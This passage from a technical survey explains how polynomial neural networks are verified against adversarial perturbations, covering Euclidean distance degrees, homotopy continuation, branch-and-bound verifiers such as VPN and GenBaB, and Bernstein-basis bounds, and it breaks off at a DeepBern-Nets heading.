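2. **Correct.** The step leaves the tracker slightly off the path, so it applies Newton's method at the new value of t. If Newton's method does not converge, the tracker goes back and tries a shorter step.

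At the end, the program keeps the solutions whose imaginary parts are below a small tolerance and selects the one nearest to ξ.

The start system determines the number of paths. Bézout's bound on the number of solutions is the product of the equations' degrees. All n + 1 equations here have degree D, so the bound is Dⁿ⁺¹. For the running example, the bound is 8, but the system has only four solutions, so the other four paths would diverge to infinity. For a network with two wide layers of square activations and ten inputs, the bound is 4,194,304, about 36 times the true number of solutions.

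The monodromy method avoids these wasted paths by choosing a solution first and then building a problem around it. The program picks a random x, a random λ and random weights, sets a bias so that m(x) = 0, and sets ξ to x + λ∇m(x). This makes x a critical point for that ξ. The program then moves the weights and ξ around a closed loop and follows the solution, which may end at a different solution when the loop closes. It repeats this with new loops until no more solutions appear, then follows all of them to the network and input of interest. To verify another input on the same network, it only has to move ξ and follow the solutions again.

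Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with eight inputs, two classes and a hidden layer of 6 or 10 neurons. They trained each network to misclassify points just inside the ball around some test inputs, so that a sound verifier had to reject those inputs. Their verifier rejected all 80 such inputs. Of another 80 inputs without a planted counterexample, it found between 20% and 60% to be non-robust, depending on the network and the radius. Each input took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with square activations and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubic activations.

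### The Euclidean distance degree

The number of real critical points depends on the input, but the number of complex ones is the same for almost every input. This number is the Euclidean distance (ED) degree of the boundary. In two dimensions it is easy to derive for a generic polynomial of degree D. The vectors x − ξ and ∇m are parallel when

(x₁ − ξ₁)·∂m/∂x₂ − (x₂ − ξ₂)·∂m/∂x₁ = 0,

which is another equation of degree D. Two generic curves of degree D meet in D² complex points, so the ED degree is D². For the running example it is 4.

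For a generic polynomial of degree D in n variables, the ED degree is

D(1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹),

and no polynomial of that degree exceeds it. Alexandr and colleagues prove how networks with generic weights compare with this maximum in three cases:

- With one hidden layer of h neurons, the count is the same expression with D = d and with n replaced by the smaller of n and h. For squares it is just twice that smaller number.
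- With several hidden layers that are all at least as wide as the input, the count reaches the maximum for D = dˢ.
- If the first layer is at least as wide as the input and every later hidden layer has a single neuron, the count is D(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

The proof for wide networks needs only one example that attains the maximum count. Setting most weights to zero makes the network compute x₁ᴰ, …, xₙᴰ separately and add them with generic coefficients, and the resulting polynomial attains this maximum. Generic weights give the largest count the architecture allows, so they attain it too.

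In the third case, the first hidden layer and the weights after it produce one polynomial P of degree d. The remaining layers apply a polynomial of degree dˢ⁻¹ to the value of P. The margin is therefore zero exactly when P equals one of dˢ⁻¹ constants, so the boundary consists of dˢ⁻¹ separate surfaces of degree d. The total count is the sum of the counts for these surfaces.

For ten inputs and square activations, the numbers are:

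| Hidden layers | All layers wide | One neuron in each layer after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 118,096 | 40 |
| 3 | 376,633,664 | 80 |

In the timing test, the networks with ten cubic neurons had 765 critical points and took about 6 milliseconds per critical point. At that rate, a network with ten inputs and two wide layers of squaring neurons would take about 12 minutes per test input, and one with three such layers would take almost four weeks. These estimates don't account for the higher degree of the equations. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the number of critical points for two wide layers has 375 digits. A first layer of ten neurons would reduce it to 118,096, for the same reason that it shrinks a sum-of-squares certificate.

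No formula is known for widths in between, so Alexandr and colleagues computed some cases numerically. The next table lists their results alongside the values from the two formulas for the same degree and number of inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation degree | Width-one formula | Computed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
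| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 63 | 333 | 657 |

The position of a narrow layer greatly affects the number of critical points. With three inputs and cubic activations, layers of width 3 then 2 give 333 critical points, while layers of width 2 then 3 give 81. The smaller count equals the maximum for two inputs because the narrow first layer removes a variable.

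Alexandr and colleagues say the counts are lower because these networks can express only a small part of the space of polynomials of their degree. This can't be the whole explanation, because wide deep networks also express only a tiny part of that space, as the section on composition showed, and they still reach the maximum count.

### Attention without the softmax

Alexandr and colleagues also computed ED degrees for one layer of lightning self-attention, whose output is cubic, followed by a two-class linear readout. A generic cubic in N variables has ED degree 3(2ᴺ − 1), and the attention layers always had fewer critical points.

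| Input entries N | Largest count for attention | Generic cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 45 |
| 6 | 143 | 189 |
| 8 | 479 | 765 |
| 9 | 895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

The gap widens from 13% at four entries to 62% at ten. Restricting the weight matrices reduces the count much further. With a single token, a rank-one attention matrix and a one-row value matrix, the count is 12 whatever the token's length. The margin is then a constant plus a multiple of the product of three weighted sums, so it depends on only three directions in the input space. For a fixed number of entries, a few long tokens generally give more critical points than many short ones.

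The largest inputs in these experiments had ten entries, for example two tokens of five numbers each. Adding an entry still roughly doubles the count in some cases, and a token in a real language model has hundreds or thousands of entries. The counts come from monodromy, which stops when new loops stop producing new solutions, so they have strong numerical support but are not proved.

### Real critical points

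Only real critical points can be adversarial examples, and there are usually far fewer of them than the ED degree. An ellipse has ED degree 4, but *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (Huang and Rodriguez, 2026) reports an average of about 3.05 real critical points in an experiment with 100,000 random inputs. The difference is much larger at higher degrees.

Alexandr and colleagues derive the average for networks with one very wide hidden layer, activation tᵈ and random Gaussian weights. As the width grows, the output of such a network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values and derivatives are jointly normal. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of zeros of a random function as an integral over the joint distribution of its value and derivatives. Applied to the critical-point equations, it gives an exact answer for one input variable,

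d/√(2d − 1).

For d = 50 this is about 5, compared with 50 complex critical points. They prove that for any fixed number of inputs n, the average grows at most like d to the power n/2, while the complex count grows like dⁿ.

The bound includes an unspecified constant that depends on n, so it does not show how the average grows as inputs are added, which is the more pressing question for images. It also covers only one hidden layer. It does not make homotopy continuation faster, because we cannot tell in advance which paths will end at real points, so the tracker has to follow all of them.

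The number of real critical points changes at inputs where two of them merge. These inputs form the ED discriminant. To compute it, Alexandr and colleagues add the condition that two solutions coincide to the critical-point equations, then eliminate x and λ, which leaves a polynomial in the input ξ alone.

For the running example, this polynomial has degree 6. At (1, 0) it equals −675, and negative values mean that two of the four critical points are real, which matches the calculation above. As the input moves right from there along the x₁-axis, it crosses the discriminant at about x₁ = 2.43, and beyond that all four critical points are real. The input (−2, 0) lies on the discriminant, and two of its critical points coincide at (−0.8, 0.4).

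Elimination was infeasible even for small attention layers, so they mapped the discriminant by sampling for a layer with two tokens of two numbers each. They followed the layer's 17 complex critical points to 15,000 inputs on each of several plane slices. The number of real critical points was always odd, because the non-real ones come in pairs, and it was nine in one region.

Alexandr and colleagues describe the discriminant as separating easier inputs from harder ones. That makes sense for gradient-based attacks, since additional real critical points can be local minima where the search gets stuck. But their verifier follows the same number of paths on both sides of the discriminant. It has difficulty with inputs close to the discriminant, where two solutions nearly coincide and rounding errors can make them hard to tell apart.

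### Weights that give a simpler boundary

Particular weights can lower the ED degree below the value for generic weights. Alexandr and colleagues call the set of such weights the parameter discriminant and describe it completely for one hidden layer of squares. Write the margin as xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, with A symmetric, and let M be the larger symmetric matrix obtained by bordering A with b/2 and putting c in the corner. If A has r distinct nonzero eigenvalues, the ED degree is

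- 2r if the rank of M is one more than that of A, the usual case,
- 2r + 1 if it is two more, as for a parabola,
- 2r − 2 if the ranks are equal, as for two crossing lines.

The ED degree therefore equals its generic value 2n only if det A ≠ 0, det M ≠ 0 and A has n distinct eigenvalues. In two dimensions, the ED degree is 4 for an ellipse or hyperbola, 3 for a parabola, and 2 for a circle or a pair of crossing lines.

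The running example is close to the last case. Its margin is h₂ − h₁ − 1, where the 1 is the difference between the two output biases. If the biases were equal, the margin would be a difference of two squares,

h₂ − h₁ = (2x₁ − x₂ + 1)(4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1),

and the boundary would be two straight lines. The critical points would be the perpendicular projections of the input onto the lines. From (1, 0) the distances are 3/√5, about 1.34, and exactly 1, so the robust radius would be 1.

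This suggests training networks to have simple boundaries. Alexandr and colleagues tried this on XOR data, where the class of a point depends on whether its two coordinates have the same sign. They trained a quadratic network twice, the second time with an added penalty of 0.1(det M)². The penalty moved the boundary from a hyperbola towards the pair of lines x₁x₂ = 0, and they report that the ED degree fell from 4 to 2.

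The experiment is only an illustration. Crossing lines are the natural boundary for XOR, so the data already favored the boundary that the penalty encourages, and solving for two critical points instead of four saves no noticeable time. For ten inputs, making det M zero would reduce the number of critical points only from 20 to 18. The ED degree also drops only when det M is exactly zero, whereas a penalty just makes it small. A boundary that is nearly a pair of lines still has four critical points, two of them close to the crossing. Getting the lower count would require adjusting the trained weights to make det M exactly zero.

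### What the count measures

The ED degree is the number of solutions a method must compute to find all critical points. Verification needs only the nearest one, which can sometimes be found without computing all the others.

One layer of squares over a ball is the clearest case. For small positive λ, the function

½‖x − ξ‖² + λm(x)

is convex and has a single minimiser x(λ). As λ increases, the margin at x(λ) falls. Suppose it reaches zero at some λ while the function is still convex. Any other boundary point also has m = 0, and it cannot give the function a smaller value, so it is at least as far from ξ. The point x(λ) is therefore the nearest boundary point, and repeatedly halving an interval of λ values finds it. In the running example the function is convex for μ between 0 and 1.618, and the only root in that range is 0.885. A verifier never has to look at the other three. For a CIFAR-10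 image and a wide layer of squares the ED degree is 6,144, and apart from degenerate cases the same search finds the one point that matters. This is the S-lemma again, with 1/(2λ) as its multiplier.

Networks that narrow to one neuron after a first layer of squares have an equally simple shortcut. The values of the quadratic P over a ball fill an interval, and solving two trust region problems gives its endpoints. Each later layer squares a single number, so its output interval is easy to compute exactly. An extra layer doubles the ED degree but adds only one such interval computation.

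In some cases the decision boundary has no real points. The margin 1 + a₁x₁⁴ + … + a₁₀x₁₀⁴, with generic positive coefficients, has an ED degree of 118,096. But it is at least 1 everywhere because its coefficients are positive and its powers are even, so none of the critical points of the distance problem is real.

So the ED degree is not a lower bound on the work every algorithm must do, but it does agree with the known hardness results for wide networks over a ball. With one layer, moving from squares to cubes changes the ED degree's growth in n from linear to exponential and the problem from tractable to NP-hard. With two wide layers of squares, the ED degree is exponential and the problem is NP-hard. The ED degree is therefore a reasonable first guess at how hard an architecture is to verify, though the examples above show that it can be far off for a particular network.

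A low ED degree can also be misleading. Alexandr and colleagues point out that each linear piece of a ReLU network has a flat boundary, with ED degree 1. Verifying such a network is hard because of the number of pieces, which the ED degree of a single piece does not reflect.

### Boxes and other distances

All these counts are for straight-line distance, and Alexandr and colleagues leave other distances to future work. Most robustness benchmarks use boxes, and the nearest boundary point may lie on a corner or edge of the box, so a method based on critical points has to treat every face separately. A box in n dimensions has 3ⁿ faces, counting everything from corners to the interior, which is 59,049 for ten inputs.

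The maximum-cut networks from the section on sum-of-squares certificates show that this is a real obstacle. Their ED degree is at most 2n, yet verifying them over a box is NP-hard.

Changing the units of the input variables can change the ED degree. If the distance weights some variables more than others, a circle becomes equivalent to an ellipse, and its ED degree rises from 2 to 4. Huang and Rodriguez give the example of 3 × 2 matrices of rank at most one, a set with ED degree 2 for the ordinary distance and 10 when each entry has its own generic weight. The formulas for generic network weights are less sensitive to units, since rescaling the inputs of a wide network gives another network with generic weights.

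### Can one trust the result?

In exact arithmetic, homotopy continuation finds every isolated solution with probability one. Alexandr and colleagues therefore call their certificates exact, but their program uses floating-point numbers. Huang and Rodriguez, whose software computes ED degrees the same way, warn that the numerical methods can undercount because some paths fail, for instance by diverging to infinity. A tracker can also jump between paths that come close together.

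For verification, losing a solution is worse than getting a loose semidefinite bound. If homotopy continuation misses the nearest critical point, the computed radius is too large and the certificate is false. The tolerance for imaginary parts creates the same risk, since a real solution computed inaccurately may be classified as complex and discarded. No such failure appeared with the 80 planted counterexamples, but the networks tested had at most 765 critical points per input.

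Known ED degrees can help show that a program has found every solution. Interval arithmetic can prove that a small region around a computed point contains exactly one true solution. If the program proves this for as many separate points as the ED degree formula allows, it has not missed any. This check works for architectures that reach a proven count. For the intermediate widths and the attention layers, the expected count itself comes from path tracking, so matching it is weaker evidence that no solution was missed.

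Numerical trouble also affects verifiers that use other methods. Existing benchmarks mostly lack known answers, and the annual competition for neural network verifiers settles some disagreements by majority vote. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test problems whose correct answers they could prove in advance. They used these to find several tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. Their tests for polynomial networks use boxes and start from a boundary with a controlled shape. Even then, one known boundary point does not show that an input is robust, because another branch of the boundary may be closer.

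### Exact symbolic methods

Symbolic algebra avoids rounding. A Gröbner basis is a rewritten form of a system of polynomial equations that lets one eliminate the unknowns one by one, much as Gaussian elimination does for linear equations. In the running example, this elimination produces the quartic in μ. In general, it produces a polynomial in one unknown whose degree is typically the ED degree. For two wide layers of squares on ten inputs, that degree would be 118,096, and the coefficients would usually be enormous. Exact methods can then isolate all the polynomial's real roots.

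Ernst Mayr and Albert Meyer showed in 1982 that the degrees of the polynomials in a Gröbner basis can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The critical-point equations normally have finitely many solutions, and for such systems the known bounds are singly exponential. The ED degree grows in the same way, but computing a Gröbner basis usually takes much longer per solution than following a path.

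Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in 1975, handles inequalities as well as equations. It divides the input space into cells on which each polynomial in the problem has a constant sign, then checks one sample point in each cell. It can therefore verify a network over a ball, a box or any other region that polynomial inequalities describe, even when the boundary has sharp tips. However, James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that its running time can be doubly exponential in the number of variables. Verifying robustness only requires deciding whether a counterexample exists. James Renegar and others found singly exponential algorithms for problems of this form, but they remain mainly of theoretical interest.

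## Branch and bound with convex lower bounds

Verification needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not every critical point. If a quick bound is negative, a verifier can split the region and bound the margin on each piece, where the margin varies less. This approach, called branch and bound, dates to Ailsa Land and Alison Doig's 1960 work on discrete optimisation. In 2022, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it in VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks), the first verifier for polynomial networks.

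VPN checks product networks over a box, one rival class at a time. It adapts a procedure from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019):

1. Take the piece with the lowest lower bound and cut it in half across its widest side.
2. Run gradient descent on the margin in each half. If it finds a point where the margin is zero or negative, stop and report an adversarial example.
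3. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each half, and discard any half where the bound is positive.
4. Repeat until no pieces remain. The input is then robust against that rival.

The number of pieces depends mostly on how tight the lower bound is.

### Interval bounds

The simplest lower bound comes from interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every later value. For a weighted sum, it finds the new lower end by multiplying each positive weight by the lower end of its term's range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adding the results. For a product, it multiplies the ends of the two ranges in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. One pass through the network gives a range for the margin, and the lower end of that range is the lower bound.

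These ranges are often much too wide because the method ignores the fact that different factors depend on the same input. Take the margin

g(z) = z(1 + z)(1 − z) + ½,

which a product network with one input and three layers can compute. For z between −1 and 1, the factors have the ranges [−1, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 2], so the lower bound is −4 + ½ = −3.5. The true minimum is about 0.115. The first factor is −1 only at z = −1, where the second factor is zero.

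Interval bounds become exact as the pieces shrink, so branch and bound with them is complete. In this example, it has to bound 17 intervals to prove that the margin is positive.

### Making the margin convex

VPN gets a better bound by applying interval arithmetic to the second derivatives. On a box where each input zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, it replaces the margin g with

g_α(z) = g(z) + α Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ), with α ≥ 0.

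Inside the box, every product in the sum is zero or negative, so g_α is never above g. The added term also raises the second derivative in every direction by 2α. A large enough α therefore makes g_α convex, so gradient descent converges to its global minimum, which is a lower bound for g in the box.

The condition on α involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest second derivative over all directions. If this eigenvalue is at least −λ throughout the box, for some λ ≥ 0, then α = λ/2 is enough. Claire Adjiman and Christodoulos Floudas introduced the technique in 1996 for general global optimisation.

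In the example, g(z) = ½ + z − z³ and its second derivative is −6z, which ranges from −6 to 6. So α = 3, and

g_α(z) = ½ + z − z³ + 3(z² − 1)

has a minimum of about −2.58. This is better than −3.5 but still negative, so the verifier cuts the interval at 0. On the right half, α is 3 again, and the minimum of g + 3z(z − 1) is 0.115. On the left half, the second derivative is never negative, so g is already convex and the bound is its exact minimum, 0.115. Three intervals are enough.

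VPN computes α once for the whole box and uses it on every piece. With α = 3 throughout, the left half gets a bound of −0.63, and the proof takes seven intervals. A fixed α saves work on each piece, but the bound is looser on pieces where lower curvature would allow a smaller α.

The added term lowers the margin by at most α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths. Halving every side divides this maximum by four, but only roughly halves the error of interval bounds. VPN is complete because the maximum goes to zero as the pieces shrink.

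For images, completeness is mostly theoretical. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, and cutting the range of one input in half reduces the limit by only one part in 4,096. Halving the limit everywhere would take cuts along 2,048 inputs, which would produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ pieces. VPN can therefore verify an image only if the bound on the whole box is already nearly good enough. It often is for small ε, because the margin is then almost linear and its minimum is at or near a corner of the box, where the added term is zero.

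For a margin of degree 2, VPN's bound is closely related to the order-1 sum-of-squares certificate over a box, because both subtract a constant multiple of each box constraint. If every input had its own α and we chose them all optimally, the convex bound would equal the order-1 bound. VPN uses a valid α that it can compute quickly, even for thousands of inputs, rather than searching for the best values.

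### Bounding curvature without storing the Hessian

VPN never expands the network into a single polynomial. An image from STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, has 27,648 values, and a degree-4 polynomial in that many variables has about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ coefficients. Even its Hessian has 764 million entries.

The factored form makes both unnecessary. If a neuron has the value p after one layer and x = (w·z + 1)p after the next, then

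∇²x = ∇p wᵀ + w(∇p)ᵀ + (w·z + 1)∇²p,

where ∇² denotes the Hessian. Each layer adds two outer products of vectors to a multiple of the previous Hessian. Interval arithmetic on this formula gives a range for every entry of the margin's Hessian.

VPN turns these ranges into a lower bound on the eigenvalues. It builds a matrix L by taking the midpoint of each range and then subtracting from each diagonal entry half the total width of the ranges in its row. The smallest eigenvalue of L is no higher than that of any Hessian within the ranges, because subtracting L from such a Hessian leaves a symmetric matrix in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite.

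The power method then estimates the largest absolute eigenvalue ρ of L by repeatedly multiplying a vector by L and rescaling it. VPN sets α = ρ/2. The product of an outer product abᵀ and a vector v is just a scaled by the number b·v, so VPN never stores L, and each multiplication takes time proportional to the degree times the number of inputs times the hidden width.

This choice of α can be larger than necessary, because the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value may be positive. The margin of the running example has Hessian eigenvalues of about −6.18 and 16.18, so α = 3.09 would be enough, but VPN's rule gives 8.09. Over the box of half-width 0.5 around (1, 0), the smaller α gives a lower bound of 2.75, which is the exact minimum, and the larger α gives 2.54. Interval bounds alone give −3.25.

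Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that VPN converges to the true minimum, but their proof assumes exact bounds. Both iterative steps err in the unsafe direction if they stop early, because gradient descent approaches the minimum of g_α from above and the power method approaches ρ from below. The error in gradient descent is easy to remove. A tangent plane to a convex function never rises above it, so the plane's minimum over the box, which has a simple formula, is a rigorous lower bound.

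### Results from 2022

Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find global minima of nonconvex quadratics. They tested degree-2 networks with 16 hidden entries, giving VPN 60 seconds per verification problem and letting Gurobi run until it converged.

| Dataset | ε | VPN time | Gurobi time | Images VPN left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00725 | 1.76 s | 16.6 s | 0 of 961 |
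| MNIST | 0.06 | 1.5 s | 4.47 s | 16 of 961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/610 | 1.03 s | 328 s | 0 of 460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.92 s | 87.9 s | 5 of 460 |
| STL-10 | 1/610 | 5.06 s | out of memory | 0 of 362 |

VPN was much faster than Gurobi, but Gurobi gave a definite answer for every image in the datasets it could load. Gurobi ran out of memory on STL-10 because the margin was in expanded form, which has a coefficient for every pair of pixels. A lifted version, with variables for the network's 32 weighted sums, would not have needed this matrix of coefficients. The comparison is therefore better evidence for keeping the margin in factored form than for VPN's bounding method.

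Another experiment compared the bounds from convexification with interval bounds and those of DeepT-Fast, a 2021 verifier for transformers, on MNIST networks of degrees 2 to 7. DeepT-Fast writes each value as a combination of shared unknowns, so it tracks some of the dependence between factors. For small ε, convexification gave significantly tighter bounds than both at every degree. Interval bounds were tighter than convexification's only when the degree and ε were both high, and at such ε adversarial examples are easy to find anyway. A variant of VPN with a separate α for each input gave looser bounds than the single-α version at degrees below 5.

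The main results are for convolutional product networks. The last column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and for which an attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could verify a higher percentage.

| Dataset and degree | ε | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
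| MNIST, 4 | 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL-10, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

At the smaller radii, VPN verified almost every image that could be verified. On CIFAR-10 with degree 4, doubling ε to 2/255 left nearly half of such images unverified. VPN was also much slower than DeepT-Fast, taking 50 seconds instead of 2.3 on MNIST at ε = 0.015 and 2,481 seconds instead of 26 on STL-10.

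### How the degree comes back

VPN avoids the huge number of coefficients of a high-degree polynomial, but its bounds still loosen as the degree rises. In an appendix, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested fully connected networks of degrees 5 and 8 on MNIST. They compared the results with published results from the verifier β-CROWN for ReLU networks with similar numbers of weights.

| Degree and width | VPN verified | Upper bound | Similar ReLU network: verified | Upper bound |
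|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, width 30 | 24.7% | 81.1% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| 5, width 81 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| 8, width 24 | 0.0% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| 8, width 70 | 0.6% | 91.6% | 73.5% | 91.1% |

At degree 8, VPN verified almost none of the images, although attacks failed on most of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer. They add that low-degree networks can often match the accuracy of higher-degree ones.

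Curvature can grow quickly with the degree, which adds to the difficulty caused by interval errors. The chain of Chebyshev layers from the section on composition shows both effects. Each neuron computes h = 2t² − 1, where t is the previous neuron's value, and the chain rule gives h″ = 4(t′)² + 4t·t″. Suppose the margin is the last neuron's value plus 1.5, so its minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.5. The last column gives the number of equal pieces guaranteed to be enough if α comes from the interval bound.

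| Layers | Degree | Lowest second derivative | Interval bound on it | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −16 | −16 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | −139 | −320 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | −1,959 | −5,376 | 74 |
| 5 | 32 | about −30,400 | −87,040 | 296 |

After five layers, the interval bound is nearly three times too low, but the true curvature also grows about sixteenfold per layer, so even perfect bounds on the second derivatives would leave a lot of splitting. These numbers are for a single input. With n inputs, cutting every side this finely raises the number of pieces to the n-th power.

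More inputs also loosen the bound on the eigenvalues, because each diagonal entry of L has half the total width of its row subtracted from it. In an experiment with STL-10 images at three sizes, a degree-4 network and ε = 1/255, VPN verified 4.8% of the full-size images, against an upper bound of 10.6%. At 32 × 32 pixels it verified 17.9%, against an upper bound of 18.0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think that networks with smaller inputs learn more robust features, which would explain the higher upper bound. The shorter rows of L probably help to explain why VPN came so much closer to that bound.

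### Linear bounds on products and powers

Most general verifiers now use linear bound propagation, the technique behind SDP-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines it with splitting for arbitrary nonlinear operations. The method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition in 2023 and 2024.

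To bound a product xy from below, multiply two inequalities that already hold. If x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and so

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓl_y.

The upper limits of x and y give another such plane, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. Shi and colleagues adjust the weights with gradient-based optimisation to improve the final bound on the margin. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the same kind of plane for the dot products in attention.

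On an interval, the square function lies below the chord joining its endpoints and above each of its tangents. In the running example, the margin is h₂ − h₁ − 1, where h₂ is the square of t₂ = 4 + 3u + v and h₁ is the square of t₁ = 1 + u + 2v. Over the box of half-width 0.5, t₂ ranges from 2 to 6 and t₁ from −0.5 to 2.5. The chord gives h₁ ≤ 2t₁ + 1.25, and the tangent at the midpoint t₂ = 4 gives h₂ ≥ 8t₂ − 16. Together they bound the margin below by −1.25, which is too low to show that the margin is positive. The tangent at t₂ = 2 instead bounds the margin below by 7.75 + 10u, whose minimum over the box is 2.75. This is also the exact minimum of the margin.

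GenBaB splits the ranges of values inside the network, such as t₁ and t₂, instead of the input ranges. This suits a narrow network on large images. A degree-2 product network with 16 hidden entries has only 32 weighted sums to split, however many pixels the image has.

Shi and colleagues tested no polynomial networks, but several of their networks contained products. One benchmark checks a network's plans for a power grid, with constraints that include products and squares. GenBaB verified 22 of its 23 cases, and an attack disproved the other. Without splitting, GenBaB verified 16. On four small vision transformers, splitting raised the number of verified images from 1–11 to 49–72.

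Most of these gains came from splitting ReLUs, which these models also contain. Splitting only ReLUs verified 21 of the power-grid cases, and on each transformer GenBaB verified at most two more images than splitting only ReLUs did. On three LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with products but no ReLUs, splitting added only two to five verified images out of 100. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that splitting would make a deep polynomial network verifiable.

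Bounds also loosen more with depth when the activation is a square. A ReLU never widens an interval, but squaring can. If an interval of width w and centre c does not contain zero, its square has width 2|c|w, so errors grow from layer to layer when |c| is above ½.

Bounding each operation separately also loosens the overall bound, because it adds up the maximum of each term even if no single input attains all of them. Splitting can reduce this looseness but not eliminate it. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) compares such bounds with a moment relaxation that treats all the second-order terms of an attention head together. In the triangle network from the maximum-cut example, each of the three neurons is at most 4 over the box, so separate bounds give 12 for their sum, while the order-1 relaxation gives 9.

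Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, return to second derivatives. Instead of bounding the Hessian over the whole region, they compute it at the centre and bound how fast it can change. For a ball of radius r around c, the corresponding lower bound on the margin is

g(c) − ‖∇g(c)‖r − ½μr² − Lr³/6.

Here −μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or zero if that eigenvalue is positive, and L bounds how fast the Hessian changes. For the one-variable example on [−1, 1], this gives −1.5, compared with −2.58 from convexification. The method for computing L assumes that the activation and its first two derivatives have bounded slopes. A square or cube activation meets this condition only on a bounded range, so a verifier would first have to bound the input to every neuron.

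Bound propagation is also used for general optimisation, including polynomial problems unrelated to neural networks. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to minimise a function over a box subject to nonlinear constraints. Its bound on each piece of the box is looser than a conventional solver's, but a GPU can process thousands of pieces at once. GEAR solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi. Zhou and colleagues expect the approach to work best on highly nonlinear problems with a small or moderate number of variables, which would exclude most image classifiers. GEAR was the only one of the seven solvers tested to solve 16 of the problems, but all 16 contain exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions, so they do not show an advantage on polynomials.

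## Bernstein activations and bounds passed from layer to layer

A designer who expects to verify a network can write its polynomial activations in the Bernstein basis, which makes their ranges easy to bound. A polynomial's smallest and largest coefficients in that basis are lower and upper bounds on its values over the interval where the basis is defined.

### The Bernstein basis

On an interval from l to u, the basis polynomials of degree d are

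bₖ(x) = C(d, k)(x − l)ᵏ(u − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ/(u − l)ᵈ, for k = 0, 1, …, d.

The Bernstein polynomials b₀, b₁, …, b_d are nonnegative on the interval [l, u] because x − l and u − x are nonnegative there. By the binomial theorem, they add up to ((x − l) + (u − x))ᵈ/(u − l)ᵈ = 1. If a polynomial q equals c₀b₀ + c₁b₁ + … + c_d b_d, its value anywhere on the interval is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Since q(l) = c₀ and q(u) = c_d, a bound that comes from the first or last coefficient is exact.

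The polynomial z² − z has a minimum of −0.25 on the interval from 0 to 1. The Bernstein basis polynomials of degree 2 are (1 − z)², 2z(1 − z) and z². Since z² − z = −z(1 − z), its coefficients in this basis are 0, −½ and 0, and the smallest coefficient gives a lower bound of −0.5. Interval arithmetic on the two terms separately gives −1.

Writing the same polynomial in a Bernstein basis of higher degree can tighten the bound. Multiplying −z(1 − z) by (1 − z) + z, which equals 1, gives the degree-3 coefficients 0, −⅓, −⅓ and 0, so the bound improves to −⅓. After that it improves slowly, reaching only −0.278 at degree 10.

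Cutting the interval works better. An algorithm due to Paul de Casteljau does this by averaging neighbouring coefficients until one number is left:

- 0, −½, 0
- −¼, −¼
- −¼

The first number in each row is a coefficient on the left half: 0, −¼, −¼. The last number in each row, read from the bottom up, is a coefficient on the right half: −¼, −¼, 0. The lower bound is now −¼, the exact minimum. Cutting at any other point uses weighted averages instead. In general, the error of the bound shrinks with the square of the interval's width.

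### DeepBern-Nets

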